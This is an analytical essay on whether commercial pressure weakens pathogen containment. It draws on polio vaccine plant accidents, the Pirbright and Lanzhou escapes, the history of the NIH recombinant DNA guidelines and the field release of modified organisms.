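The earliest was in April 2017 at Bilthoven in the Netherlands, where the spill turned some of the type 2 virus into a fine mist. Wild type 2 had been officially extinct outside such facilities for less than two years. One of two vaccinated operators caught the virus and shed it for 29 days after the accident (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2017, *Response to a wild poliovirus type 2 (WPV2)-shedding event following accidental exposure*). The operator stayed at home for 32 days, but for the first week the household toilet emptied into the sewer, and one sewer pit downstream kept testing positive for at least 20 days after health officials began collecting the waste. Nobody else became infected. Duizer and colleagues note that the WHO's containment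 standard required tight control of the virus but gave no practical advice on what to do with an infected employee who goes home.

In September 2017 a pipe tore off at GSK's plant in Wavre, Belgium, and soaked a worker's forearm with type 3 poliovirus. GSK telephoned the national public health institute that evening, and the worker went into hospital isolation. The Risk Assessment Group's *Primary Risk Assessment Polio incident GSK* (2017) records that all the rapid tests over the next 17 days were negative, and that the company's emergency plan for polio spills had no instructions for looking after an exposed employee.

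GSK was slower to report the July 2018 spill at Rixensart. An anonymous caller told the regional health agency about it almost a month later, and GSK informed the national authorities that same day. Staff had cleaned and closed the room after the spill, but it reopened a week later, before the results of routine swabs came back. The company closed it again when one swab looked positive. More specific tests were negative, and the Risk Assessment Group judged the risk to the public very low. But it asked for immediate reporting in future, and described the event as GSK's "third (reported)" incident since 2014.

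The last of the four happened in France in November 2018, inside a BSL-3 production area. Jeannoël, Antona and colleagues (2020) report in *Risk Assessment and Virological Monitoring Following an Accidental Exposure* that five operators were next to the tank in goggles, masks and full overalls, and that one still became infected. This plant was working with a weakened vaccine strain, and the worker shed live virus for less than 15 days. Health officials didn't require isolation because children returning from vaccination campaigns abroad were already bringing the same kind of virus into France.

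Loose pipes are a hazard of handling liquids in bulk. A large government laboratory could have them too, but a scientist working with small tubes would not face the same risk. The volume of liquid therefore explains the four accidents better than the idea that companies care less about safety.

### The breach that nobody noticed

Officials discovered the next infection at Bilthoven only because they were testing sewage. A sample collected near the site's poliovirus facilities on 15 November 2022 contained live wild poliovirus type 3. Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues (2023), in *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance*, explain that the virus had already acquired mutations, which suggested that it had been growing in a person rather than coming straight from a tank.

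Investigators then tested all 51 employees with access to the strain and found one infected. The employee had no symptoms and worked for the vaccine manufacturer Bilthoven Biologicals, according to the Dutch public health institute, RIVM. Because the employee lived in an area where vaccination coverage was below 90 per cent, the company provided a house elsewhere, which it had fitted out for isolation. The employee spent 33 days there. Tests on 27 contacts found no further infections.

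The factory was well run, and the company had vaccinated its staff and even prepared a house for any worker who became infected. But without the sewage programme, the company would not have known that a worker was infected.

### Two escapes from animal-vaccine sites

The 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak at Pirbright also began on a site with a vaccine factory. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health shared the site with Merial, a company that made foot-and-mouth vaccine. Both were working with the strain that infected nearby cattle.

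The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains into the soil, and that construction vehicles had then probably carried contaminated mud past a farm. The drains took waste from both organisations to a final treatment plant that the institute ran. Merial's factory was the more likely source because it was growing the virus in thousands of litres, while the institute was using millilitres. But the institute was responsible for the leaking drains, and people on the site had for years discussed replacing them without agreeing who would pay.

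Pirbright was partly a factory escape and partly a laboratory escape, because a commercial process probably supplied most of the virus and a public body's poor maintenance let it out. The unresolved bill for the drains fits the prediction that owners will economise on running costs, though one of those economising here was a public institution.

The escape at Lanzhou, in north-western China, infected far more people. City health officials found that an animal-vaccine factory had used expired disinfectant between late July and late August 2019 while making a vaccine against *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes long-lasting fever and joint pain. The disinfectant failed to sterilise the factory's exhaust air, and the wind carried bacteria over the surrounding area, including a veterinary research institute. By the end of 2020 more than 10,000 people had tested positive. The authorities withdrew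 the factory's licences to make the vaccine.

Fresh disinfectant costs very little, so the Lanzhou leak looks at least as much like carelessness as like a deliberate saving. It resembles the case of the forgotten smallpox vials more than that of a company weighing profit against safety. It is also an imperfect test of how well factories that make killed vaccines contain pathogens, because *Brucella* vaccines for livestock generally contain live, weakened bacteria. The factory meant to sell the organism in vials, but it had no reason to release it through its exhaust.

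### Strict containment on an industrial scale

Manufacturers of inactivated COVID-19 vaccines had to contain a dangerous virus while producing doses very quickly. Sinovac and Sinopharm in China and Bharat Biotech in India grew live SARS-CoV-2 in bulk under BSL-3 precautions and then killed it. The two Chinese companies had supplied more than three billion doses by the end of 2021, and no outbreak has been publicly confirmed to have started at any of the three companies' plants.

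This is the best example of a large commercial operation accepting strict containment. Governments were desperate for vaccine and willing to pay, so the companies could afford expensive buildings. The companies also gave up almost nothing by keeping the virus inside. Under the earlier model, a very valuable product with separable value can support high running costs if the buyer covers them.

The good record is less impressive than it seems, however. The virus was spreading almost everywhere, so a single worker infected at a plant could easily have passed for an ordinary case. After newer variants replaced the 2020 strains that the companies used, an escape would have been easier to recognise, but only if someone had sequenced the virus. The plants had also been operating for only a short time, while laboratories have maintained BSL-3 and BSL-4 for four decades.

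### Are factories leakier, or do people watch them more closely?

A fair comparison of factories and laboratories would need the number of escapes from each, the amount of work each did and the chance that someone would notice an escape. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues have data only on the escapes, and they can't attribute all of them to a factory or a laboratory.

The answer also depends on whether accidents are counted per litre of virus or per site. If a factory handled a thousand times as much virus as a laboratory and had five times as many accidents, it would be 200 times safer per litre but five times more dangerous per site, which is the measure a neighbour would care about. These figures are invented, but they show why more accidents at factories don't necessarily mean that factory workers take less care.

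Detection differs even between neighbouring countries. The Netherlands has tested the wastewater of its poliovirus facilities since 2020. Of the 74 samples technicians analysed in 2022, only the one from Bilthoven contained live virus. Belgium had no environmental surveillance in 2017, according to the Risk Assessment Group. A silent infection like the one at Bilthoven would probably have gone unnoticed there, whether the infected worker was employed by GSK or by a university.

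The Dutch programme comes closest to a fair test because it covers diagnostic laboratories as well as vaccine buildings. By early 2023 it had detected wild poliovirus three times. One detection was traced to the Bilthoven employee. Another, in 2020, came from a site that RIVM shared with two companies developing polio vaccines. NL Times' *Polio virus found in sewage at public health institute* (2020) reported that the Dutch inspectorate had suggested two possible sources, a sink in the laboratory developing the vaccine or an infected employee. Three detections, at least one of them on a shared site, are too few to compare the two kinds of owner.

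Reporting could bias the record in either direction. A company may keep quiet about an accident to protect its share price, as the anonymous call about Rixensart might suggest. But polio vaccine plants are few, well known and closely supervised, while a laboratory with a small stock of virus can have an accident that no outsider hears about. The 309 laboratory incidents mentioned earlier show that research institutions also have many failures.

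Even if factories leak more, it is hard to separate the effect of large volumes from that of the profit motive, because the commercial plants are also the ones that work at that scale. The worker in the Netherlands who infected his son in 1992 was very probably employed by a public producer, since the Dutch state made its own polio vaccine at the time. A single case can't settle the matter, but it suggests that making vaccine in bulk is risky whoever owns the plant.

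On this evidence, large-scale production probably makes an accidental escape more likely and certainly makes any escape bigger. There is little evidence that manufacturers are less careful than researchers handling the same amount of virus.

### Who is slow to meet the new standard?

We can also compare how factories and laboratories respond when containment becomes more expensive. The WHO's standard for poliovirus-essential facilities is stricter than what most of them did before. A facility must show that its work is necessary, pass audits and eventually earn a certificate of containment, the final approval. If commerce makes owners resist strict rules, factories should be taking longer than laboratories to earn that certificate.

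The number of these facilities fell from 102 in 30 countries in 2018 to 71 in 21 countries in October 2025, according to the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission*. South Africa destroyed the stocks in its only facility, which left the WHO's African region with none.

Certification has gone much more slowly. By November 2025 only three of the 57 facilities in the process were fully certified, one each in Belgium, Denmark and South Korea. Another 15 had valid interim certificates, according to GPEI's *Three facilities holding poliovirus achieve full containment certification* (2025). The commission wants every facility certified by the end of 2026, whether or not wild polio has been eradicated, but it warned that the programme would probably miss the date unless progress sped up greatly.

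GPEI's *Australia, Belgium, Hungary, Canada, France and Indonesia achieve poliovirus containment certification* has since announced certificates in six countries, bringing the total to at least nine. It repeats the end-2026 deadline, by which most of the 57 would still have to qualify.

The totals combine vaccine plants with research and diagnostic laboratories, so they don't show that commercial owners are delaying. Belgium, France and Indonesia all have polio vaccine manufacturers, so some of the newly certified facilities may be factories, but the announcements don't identify the facilities.

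The United States offers the most useful partial comparison between vaccine factories and other facilities, because it has 22 of the world's 71 poliovirus-essential facilities and makes no polio vaccine. *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities*, an account of the American programme up to 2024, reports that none of the facilities had achieved full certification. In November 2025 the global commission complained that it had no information on the state of containment there. Since none of these facilities makes vaccine, the pressure of vaccine production can't be among the reasons they are behind schedule.

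Officials found that American laboratories also often avoided the stricter standard by moving their work to poliovirus types that the rules did not yet cover. Some came back into the programme when the rules were extended to wild type 1. Others destroyed or transferred their virus. The number of American facilities with wild or vaccine-derived type 2 virus fell from 35 to eight between 2017 and 2024.

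This behaviour fits the wider model, in which both the cost of precautions and the value lost to isolation matter. It goes against the narrower prediction that manufacturers will be more reluctant to comply. A manufacturer of inactivated vaccine may have more reason to comply than a university, because it would lose its product if it gave up the pathogen. A university that finds the standard too expensive can destroy its freezer stock and study something else.

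The comparison is limited because American research laboratories may be slower than those elsewhere to meet the standard for eradicated wild polioviruses. The American authorities rely on agreements with facilities and can't compel them to meet the standard, while some other countries have put it into law. The American study's findings may also not apply to vaccine producers, according to the study itself.

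Some of the delay comes from the national authorities that have to audit the facilities, not from the owners. Romania has not set up the authority that would supervise its facility. China's authority has been unable to move any of its seven facilities to the entry stage, the certificate of participation, although the commission acknowledges its efforts. At GPEI's 2025 meeting with manufacturers, Arlene King, who chairs the commission's working group on containment, said that several national authorities lacked money, power or political support. Manufacturers and researchers were left uncertain about what they would have to do.

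### Waivers for new vaccine strains

Officials have sometimes loosened the standard, as with the temporary waiver for the new type 2 oral vaccine. According to the record of the 2025 meeting, officials still hold that all live poliovirus strains need containment, but GPEI credits the waivers with preventing interruptions to the vaccination programme.

The decision is understandable given the scale of that programme. Between the start of 2024 and October 2025, the WHO released 894 million doses of the new vaccine to the global stockpile. If every plant had needed a certificate of containment, much of that supply might have stopped, because only a handful of facilities of any kind have one.

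The "temporary" policy may last a long time, because GPEI expects it to continue until countries stop using oral polio vaccine altogether. Planners assume this will happen in 2031, provided that the campaign eradicates wild polio and ends the current outbreaks on schedule. The global commission already considers it highly unlikely that transmission of wild polio will stop by the end of 2026.

The waivers show that a containment rule was relaxed to meet a need for production. They are weaker evidence that profit was the reason, because public agencies asked for the vaccine and children in outbreak areas benefited. No comparable waiver covers the wild strains that manufacturers grow for inactivated vaccine, and releasing those strains would benefit nobody.

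### Vaccines made without live virus

Rising containment costs have encouraged manufacturers of inactivated vaccine to look for a less dangerous starting material. Traditional factories grow and then kill wild strains that can paralyse people. Some newer ones use the weakened strains from the oral vaccine instead. The French accident shows the advantage, because the strain that infected the worker posed much less danger to others than a wild strain would have. GPEI describes this method as better suited to containment than the traditional one.

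Other developers want to make polio vaccine without live virus. Their vaccines use virus-like particles, which have the outer shape of poliovirus and train the immune system to recognise it but can't infect anyone. Martin Eisenhawer, who reported on GPEI's product development at the 2025 meeting, listed lower cost as one advantage, because a factory would need much simpler containment. The Chinese company CanSino Biologics has tested one such vaccine in adults in Australia and in infants and toddlers in Indonesia.

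If these vaccines prove effective and win approval, the expense of containment will have pushed companies towards a safer product. The same wish to save money can lead an owner to neglect a drain, but here the cheaper option is also less hazardous. CanSino has developed a laboratory test of the vaccine that doesn't require infectious poliovirus, so a plant using its methods might eventually need no live poliovirus.

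## What happened to recombinant DNA containment when industry wanted to use it?

Recombinant DNA is a harder case than wild poliovirus, which is clearly dangerous. When scientists began containing recombinant DNA in the 1970s, they didn't know whether it was dangerous. The term means DNA joined from different sources and placed in a living cell, such as a human gene in a bacterium. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued strict containment rules for it in 1976. By 1983 the drug company Eli Lilly was growing modified bacteria in tanks of about 38,000 litres, and NIH had exempted most laboratory work with the standard bacterium.

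NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA soon after they became expensive, as scientists were lowering their estimates of the danger. Either the expense or the lower estimates could explain the change. The order of events helps a little in choosing between these explanations, but the rules that NIH kept help more.

### From a cancelled experiment to Asilomar

Concern about recombinant DNA began with a planned experiment that was never carried out. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, started work in December 1970 on putting a gene from a monkey virus, SV40, into a loop of DNA that could multiply in bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and her bacterium, *E. coli*, belongs to a species that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson,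 1991), Mertz described the plan at a workshop in June 1971, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues, and the group dropped the plan.

Molecular biologists were not used to strict containment. Fredrickson, NIH's director when it issued its rules, describes laboratories where people handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Many had learned little about handling pathogens.

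In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). The participants agreed that most experiments should go ahead under containment matched to the estimated risk, and that a few were too dangerous to attempt yet.

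The conference's final statement also recommended that protection be greatest at the beginning and change as people learned more about the risks. Scientists were therefore already planning to loosen the rules when no company yet had a product to sell. This makes the case weaker evidence for the commercial argument, because relaxing a provisional rule as planned is different from abandoning a rule that was meant to last.

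### Sealed rooms and feeble bacteria

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. It described the hazards as speculative and knew of no one who had created a dangerous organism by recombining DNA. It admitted that its confidence in containment rested mainly on scientists' judgement.

That judgement was based partly on simple arithmetic. Foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. NIH calculated that a modified strain that made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural relatives would fall to one in a million after about 200 generations, which could take little more than a week. However, an added gene for antibiotic resistance might help an escaped bacterium survive.

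The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), an official history, describes four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which closely resemble the biosafety levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

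Biological containment, the newer idea, meant using an organism that could hardly live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The basic level, EK1, used *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, with approved plasmids (small loops of DNA) or viruses to carry the new genes. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened K-12 further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients scarce in nature, or sensitive to sunlight and the bile in the gut. They also had to give NIH data on how well it survived.

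In the earlier model, biological containment reduces the expected harm, *H*, without confining the organism to a sealed room. It therefore suited industry well, although the most heavily weakened strains were awkward to grow.

The guidelines bound only researchers funded by NIH, and later those funded by other federal agencies, so companies did not have to follow them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of which would have brought private firms under federal control, but none reached the floor of either house. Some towns and states acted on their own. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months while a board of residents reviewed the research. The board, which included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the work under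 NIH's rules with a few additions.

Most companies chose to comply anyway. By 1983, according to Talbot, 51 had registered their safety committees with NIH. They had a good reason besides fear of an accident, since a company that openly ignored the guidelines would have strengthened the case for a law.

### The 10-litre limit and human insulin

The guidelines' 10-litre limit on cultures was the most obvious obstacle to industry. Irving Johnson (1983), in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology*, says the scientists at Asilomar chose 10 litres because it was about the most an ordinary laboratory centrifuge could conveniently handle. On his account, nobody argued that a larger volume of a safe organism was more dangerous. He was Lilly's vice president for research, so he had a stake in calling the limit arbitrary, but his explanation is plausible. Few people at Asilomar expected anyone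 to need a factory-sized tank within a decade.

Lilly wanted one because it made insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle. The American supply of these glands had dropped sharply between 1970 and 1975, while the number of insulin users was rising by 5 or 6 per cent a year. A bacterium carrying the human insulin gene could provide a supply that didn't depend on how much meat people ate.

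Containment rules affected the race to obtain the human insulin gene. Lilly's partner, a new Californian company called Genentech, had the gene built chemically, which avoided the strictest rules on copying human DNA. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to copy the gene from human tissue, and in 1978 had to fly to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's centre for research on biological weapons, to do so. In September of that year, Genentech and Lilly announced that their bacteria had made human insulin.

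Academic researchers felt the same pressure to hurry. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Priority and reputation were at stake, although sales were not. The researchers said they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

In June 1979 Lilly made the first request to exceed the 10-litre limit. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee recommended approval in September, and in October the NIH director allowed the company to use 150-litre vessels. Lilly received permission for 2,000 litres in 1980, after committee representatives and NIH officials had visited the plant. The company had to supply engineering specifications, operating procedures and details of its monitoring. By early 1983 it was routinely using 10,000-gallon tanks, almost 4,000 times the original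 limit. NIH also approved proposals to make growth hormone, somatostatin (another hormone) and interferon, a protein that helps fight viruses.

Lilly never asked to release the bacteria. Insulin is a protein, so the company could purify and sell it while the bacteria stayed in the factory. The volume limit raised *C*, the running cost, but not *L*, the value lost to isolation. As at the polio vaccine plants, production for sale put pressure on containment but did not lead to deliberate release. Lilly also asked permission for a change that no federal law prohibited.

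### How NIH exempted the standard strain

NIH loosened the rules on ordinary laboratory work in stages. The December 1978 revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. It also set up a procedure for further changes, which NIH used about every three months.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Judith Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, describes how NIH relaxed its rules in stages. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for some work with K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies, and stopped requiring many researchers to send it details of their experiments. In November it lowered containment again for additional host organisms. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines.

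Representatives of institutional biosafety committees, the local bodies that oversaw the experiments, requested that last exemption. The committees stood to save work and their institutions stood to speed up research, but the request didn't come from a company waiting to sell a drug.

In April 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance review of certain experiments.

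The K-12 exemption had limits, too. In the 2002 edition of the guidelines, NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6* does not exempt experiments with DNA from the more dangerous groups of pathogens, experiments that copy genes for toxins harmful to vertebrates, or cultures of more than 10 litres. A manufacturer growing K-12 in a large tank therefore remained within the guidelines, even though a university laboratory could work with the same strain outside them.

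### The rules for large tanks

NIH first issued recommendations for large-scale work in April 1980. Ten litres, formerly a ceiling, became the volume at which the large-scale rules begin.

The containment those rules require depends mainly on the organism. For large-scale fermentation with K-12, baker's yeast and certain strains of *Bacillus*, NIH states that precautions need be no greater than those for the same organism without added DNA. In effect, NIH was treating the joining of DNA as no hazard in itself for these hosts. A local committee can still require more containment.

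The edition in the Federal Register (1994) lists the least strict category, "good large-scale practice", followed by large-scale versions of BSL-1, BSL-2 and BSL-3. Good large-scale practice is for strains that cause no disease, make no toxins and come from hosts with a long record of safe use in industry. A company using these strains needs written instructions, trained staff, protective clothing, somewhere to wash and a plan for spills, but not airlocks or filtered exhaust.

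Precautions increase quickly from there. Even at large-scale BSL-1, workers must keep the culture in a closed system and kill the organisms before removing the liquid, and the exhaust gas must pass through a high-efficiency filter or an equivalent treatment. Large-scale BSL-3 adds double-door entry, a shower, sensors that monitor the seals and a room designed to hold a spill. The killing requirement would destroy the value of a product that consists of live organisms, but an exception allows a company to move such a product through closed pipework for final filling.

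NIH made no general provision for large-scale work with organisms that need BSL-4. Instead, it would set requirements case by case. This isn't a ban, but there is no standard set of precautions that a company can follow to get permission.

NIH let industry grow harmless bacteria in huge tanks but created no large-scale category for BSL-4, the level for the most dangerous organisms. If commercial pressure had been enough to end containment regardless of hazard, we would expect NIH to have loosened the rules for more dangerous organisms too.

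NIH's decision to set no standard for large-scale work with BSL-4 organisms is a weak test of whether containment survives commercial pressure. There is little sign that companies were lobbying to grow these organisms in bulk, and with no products in prospect, NIH did not have to forgo any. The BSL-3 rules are more informative because companies do make products from pathogens at that level. NIH allowed them to work on a large scale but required a sealed plant.

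### What the safety evidence consisted of

The scientific case for relaxing the rules relied heavily on a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in infectious disease examined the safety of K-12. Researchers had earlier fed the strain to volunteers and found that it rarely established itself in the gut. Others had transferred genes to it from *Shigella*, the bacterium that causes dysentery, without making it cause disease. A bacterium needs many traits working together to infect somebody, so adding one gene was unlikely to make K-12 infectious.

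Talbot reports a consensus at the Falmouth workshop that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, made a narrower claim in his letter to NIH of 14 July 1977, that K-12 could not become an *epidemic* pathogen. A strain that could not spread might still make a laboratory worker ill. Some participants complained that the workshop had left open whether K-12 could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut.

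Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH tested a more specific danger, that bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal with the virus. Pollack had worried about something similar. The researchers chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because a tiny dose infects mice and leaves antibodies that are easy to detect. They put the complete viral DNA into K-12, using plasmids in some experiments and a bacterial virus in others, and then fed the material to mice or injected them with it. They did this under P4 conditions at Fort Detrick in Maryland, after a local resident had failed to stop the work in court.

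The mice that received live bacteria with the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. The viral DNA was still infectious when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it. Some of the material containing two end-to-end copies of the viral DNA also infected mice when injected, although far less efficiently than the virus would have. Rowe and Martin concluded that putting the virus's DNA into K-12 made it much safer to handle. Critics replied that the few infections had come by a route that didn't exist before recombinant DNA.

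Both sides had reasonable arguments, but the comparison with the natural virus seems more useful for setting containment. Laboratories already handled polyoma, so a form many times less infectious hardly needed a P4 room.

But the experiment used only one virus and one host, and it could not show what would happen if bacteria that made a human hormone settled in somebody's gut, which was a more obvious question about Lilly's factory. A workshop in 1980 discussed that risk, and Irving Johnson reports that most participants thought there was little or none. He and Bernard Davis of Harvard also gave federal officials a paper on the safety of K-12 and of commercial equipment. Some of the case for safety therefore came from a company that wanted approval. It could still be correct, but its source makes it harder to treat evidence and commercial pressure as separate causes.

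### The case that politics settled it

The historian Susan Wright gives the main rival account. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), an essay on the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, she argues that the controversy was settled by the influence of social interests, including governments, multinational corporations, new biotechnology firms and scientists, rather than by the solution of technical problems. Her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) treats the hazard question as a case study in how a technical controversy closes, and puts "new evidence" in quotation marks in one of its headings.

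Her account could be true even if nobody faked a result. People with an interest in the outcome can influence which risks a workshop discusses, who attends it and how its conclusions reach the public. At Falmouth, for example, asking whether K-12 could start an epidemic was likely to produce a more reassuring answer than asking whether it could ever harm a worker. The *New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All" ten days after Gorbach's letter, but the workshop's full proceedings didn't appear until May 1978.

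The comparison with Britain gives this view some support. The British advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. Between 1976 and 1978, British policy differed from American policy even though scientists in both countries had access to much the same evidence, which suggests that politics affected the rules. The British rules then moved closer to the American ones as worries about international competition grew, but the evidence for K-12's safety was growing too, so it is unclear whether competition caused the change.

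Companies were involved early. Wright cites a summary of a meeting between NIH's director and private industry on 2 June 1976, three weeks before the guidelines appeared. In November the *Washington Post* reported that the drug industry was trying to change the guidelines. Park and Thacher, who were critics of the research, noted in *Dealing With Experts* (1977) that molecular biologists were already receiving invitations to brief Wall Street.

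### Which came first?

If either the evidence or commercial pressure explains why containment was loosened, it should have come before the changes.

| Date | Change in the rules | Safety evidence | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines | Hazards still speculative | NIH's director meets companies |
| Spring 1977 | The advisory committee drafts looser rules | Earlier studies of K-12 | Drug companies have already sought changes |
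| June–September 1977 | NIH publishes the draft | Falmouth workshop in June | Wall Street takes an interest |
| September–December 1978 | NIH lowers containment generally | Falmouth proceedings published in May | Human insulin announced in September |
| 1979 | NIH allows Lilly 150 litres | Rowe and Martin publish in March | Lilly applies in June |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for K-12 | NIH's risk-assessment programme is under way | Lilly is preparing large-scale production |
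| July 1981 | NIH exempts most K-12 research | Several more years of work without known harm | Clinical trials of insulin have begun |

The advisory committee started drafting looser rules before Falmouth, so the workshop can't have prompted the revision. It could still have affected the final version, which took another eighteen months. Rowe and Martin published after the December 1978 revision, so their results can't explain it unless NIH already knew them, which is possible because they worked there. NIH proposed its formal risk-assessment plan only in April 1979, after the first general loosening.

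So Wright is correct that some of the loosening came before the experiments. But the largest concession, the K-12 exemption, came more than two years after the polyoma results and four years after Falmouth.

The dates don't clearly favour the commercial explanation either. Companies were interested from the start, but NIH published its draft of looser rules a year before anyone made human insulin in bacteria. Health department officials met the drug manufacturers' association in October 1978, shortly before the general revision, and in May 1979, before Lilly's application. These meetings show that the companies had access, but the dates alone can't show what NIH would have decided without the meetings.

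Commercial interest and some of the evidence on K-12 both existed by early 1977, so the dates don't rule out either one as a cause.

NIH relaxed the rules most for hosts that seemed harmless, kept them for toxin genes and dangerous pathogens, and exempted small university experiments before factory tanks. A decision based on profit alone would not have produced that pattern. The later safety record also suggests that the reassessment was correct. Talbot reported in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard, and no outbreak is known to have come from a K-12 recombinant since then. Commercial and scientific pressure probably sped up the relaxation, but the fall in assessed hazard would probably have brought it about eventually anyway.

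### From closed tanks to open fields

Bacteria that make insulin could stay in a tank, but some modified organisms have to be released to be useful. In 1976 the NIH guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA. The 1978 revision allowed the NIH director to make exceptions, and the 1994 edition had an appendix on releasing certain plants.

The first authorised release of a modified bacterium was meant to protect crops from frost. *Pseudomonas syringae* lives on leaves and makes a protein on which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for that protein. Farmers could spray the altered bacteria on a crop, where they might crowd out the natural ones and protect the plants from a light frost. Nearly all of the product's value came from outdoor use, so *L* was close to the product's full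 value.

NIH approved Lindow's field test in 1983. Opponents led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and a federal judge stopped the test in 1984. An appeals court agreed the next year that NIH had not assessed the environmental effects properly. Some critics feared that the altered bacterium might spread and affect rainfall, since the natural one may help ice form in clouds. Supporters pointed out that bacteria without the gene already occur in nature.

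The company Advanced Genetic Sciences was developing the same kind of bacterium. In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended its permit and fined it after learning that staff had injected the bacteria into trees on the company's roof without permission. The model predicts this behavior when an owner stands to gain from using an organism outdoors and the expected penalty is small, although the company maintained that it had not broken the rules on release.

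The agency later restored the permit. After four years of lawsuits and reviews, the company sprayed the bacteria on strawberry plants at Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987, and Lindow's group began a test on potatoes a few days later. The company never brought the product to market, so the release earned little money for anyone.

Modified crops did make money. American shops began selling a slow-softening tomato in 1994, and from 1996 farmers quickly adopted soybeans that tolerated a weedkiller, and maize and cotton that resisted insects. More than nine-tenths of American maize, soybeans and cotton now come from modified seed. The US government had decided in 1986 to regulate such products mainly through existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, based on what the product was rather than how it was made.

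The European Community passed separate laws in 1990 for contained use and deliberate release. Under the release law, genetic modification was itself enough to require a special assessment. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and farmers there have since grown very few modified crops apart from one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Meanwhile, European factories routinely use modified microbes in closed tanks.

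Seed companies wanted to sell the same seeds in Europe as in America, so the difference shows that law and public opposition can keep an organism out of the fields when its developers want to release it. The comparison is inexact, though, because many European shoppers didn't want modified food and supermarkets removed it from their shelves, so companies lost less by staying out. Europe also kept importing large quantities of modified soybeans, which its livestock farmers needed for feed. Its governments restricted planting, where the domestic cost was fairly low, more than imports, where it was high.

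### When hazard and value change together

In the earlier worked example, keeping the research stock contained was worth $22 million a year, and dropping containment was worth $5 million. Containment would end if new evidence cut the first figure to $2 million or a new product raised the second to $50 million. If both happened, nobody could tell which change was needed, as with the type 3 polio vaccine strain.

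The assessed hazard of E. coli K-12 fell while its commercial value rose, and universities with nothing to sell also wanted the restrictions lifted. The case is good evidence that containment can loosen quickly when people come to believe an organism is harmless and want to use it, but poor evidence that they will release something valuable while they still believe it is dangerous. Evidence for that would have to come from an organism whose owners knew it could cause disease and whose value depended on releasing it.

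## What happens when the dangerous agent is itself the product?

Oral polio vaccine comes close to being a product that is itself a dangerous pathogen. Each dose contains live poliovirus, weakened so that it rarely causes disease, and the vaccine works only if health workers give children that virus. Doctors have known since the 1960s that it occasionally paralyses people, but governments have still given billions of doses.

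Dangerous agents can have value outside the laboratory. Landowners have released viruses that kill rabbits, companies have sold live *Salmonella* as rat poison, and clinics inject tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, one of the most lethal substances known. Restrictions held up much better for some of these agents than for others, and how much people gained from using them explains only part of the difference.

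### Why health workers release a live virus

A child swallows two drops of oral polio vaccine. The weakened virus multiplies in the gut, and the immune system learns to recognise poliovirus. The child also sheds the virus in stools for some weeks. Where sanitation is poor, other children pick it up and may become immune without being vaccinated themselves.

The injected, inactivated vaccine protects a child from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus growing in the gut and passing to others. Mondaq's *New Oral Polio Vaccine Type 2 (NOPV2) Prequalified By WHO* (2026) cites this difference, along with the oral vaccine's low cost and ease of use, as reasons many countries still prefer it.

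The vaccine paralyses roughly one person for every two or three million doses, usually the child who swallowed it. The larger risk is of outbreaks where many children are unvaccinated, because the weakened virus in the vaccine can spread there until it regains the ability to paralyse. Immunised children are mostly safe from these outbreaks, so the victims tend to be children whom vaccinators never reached.

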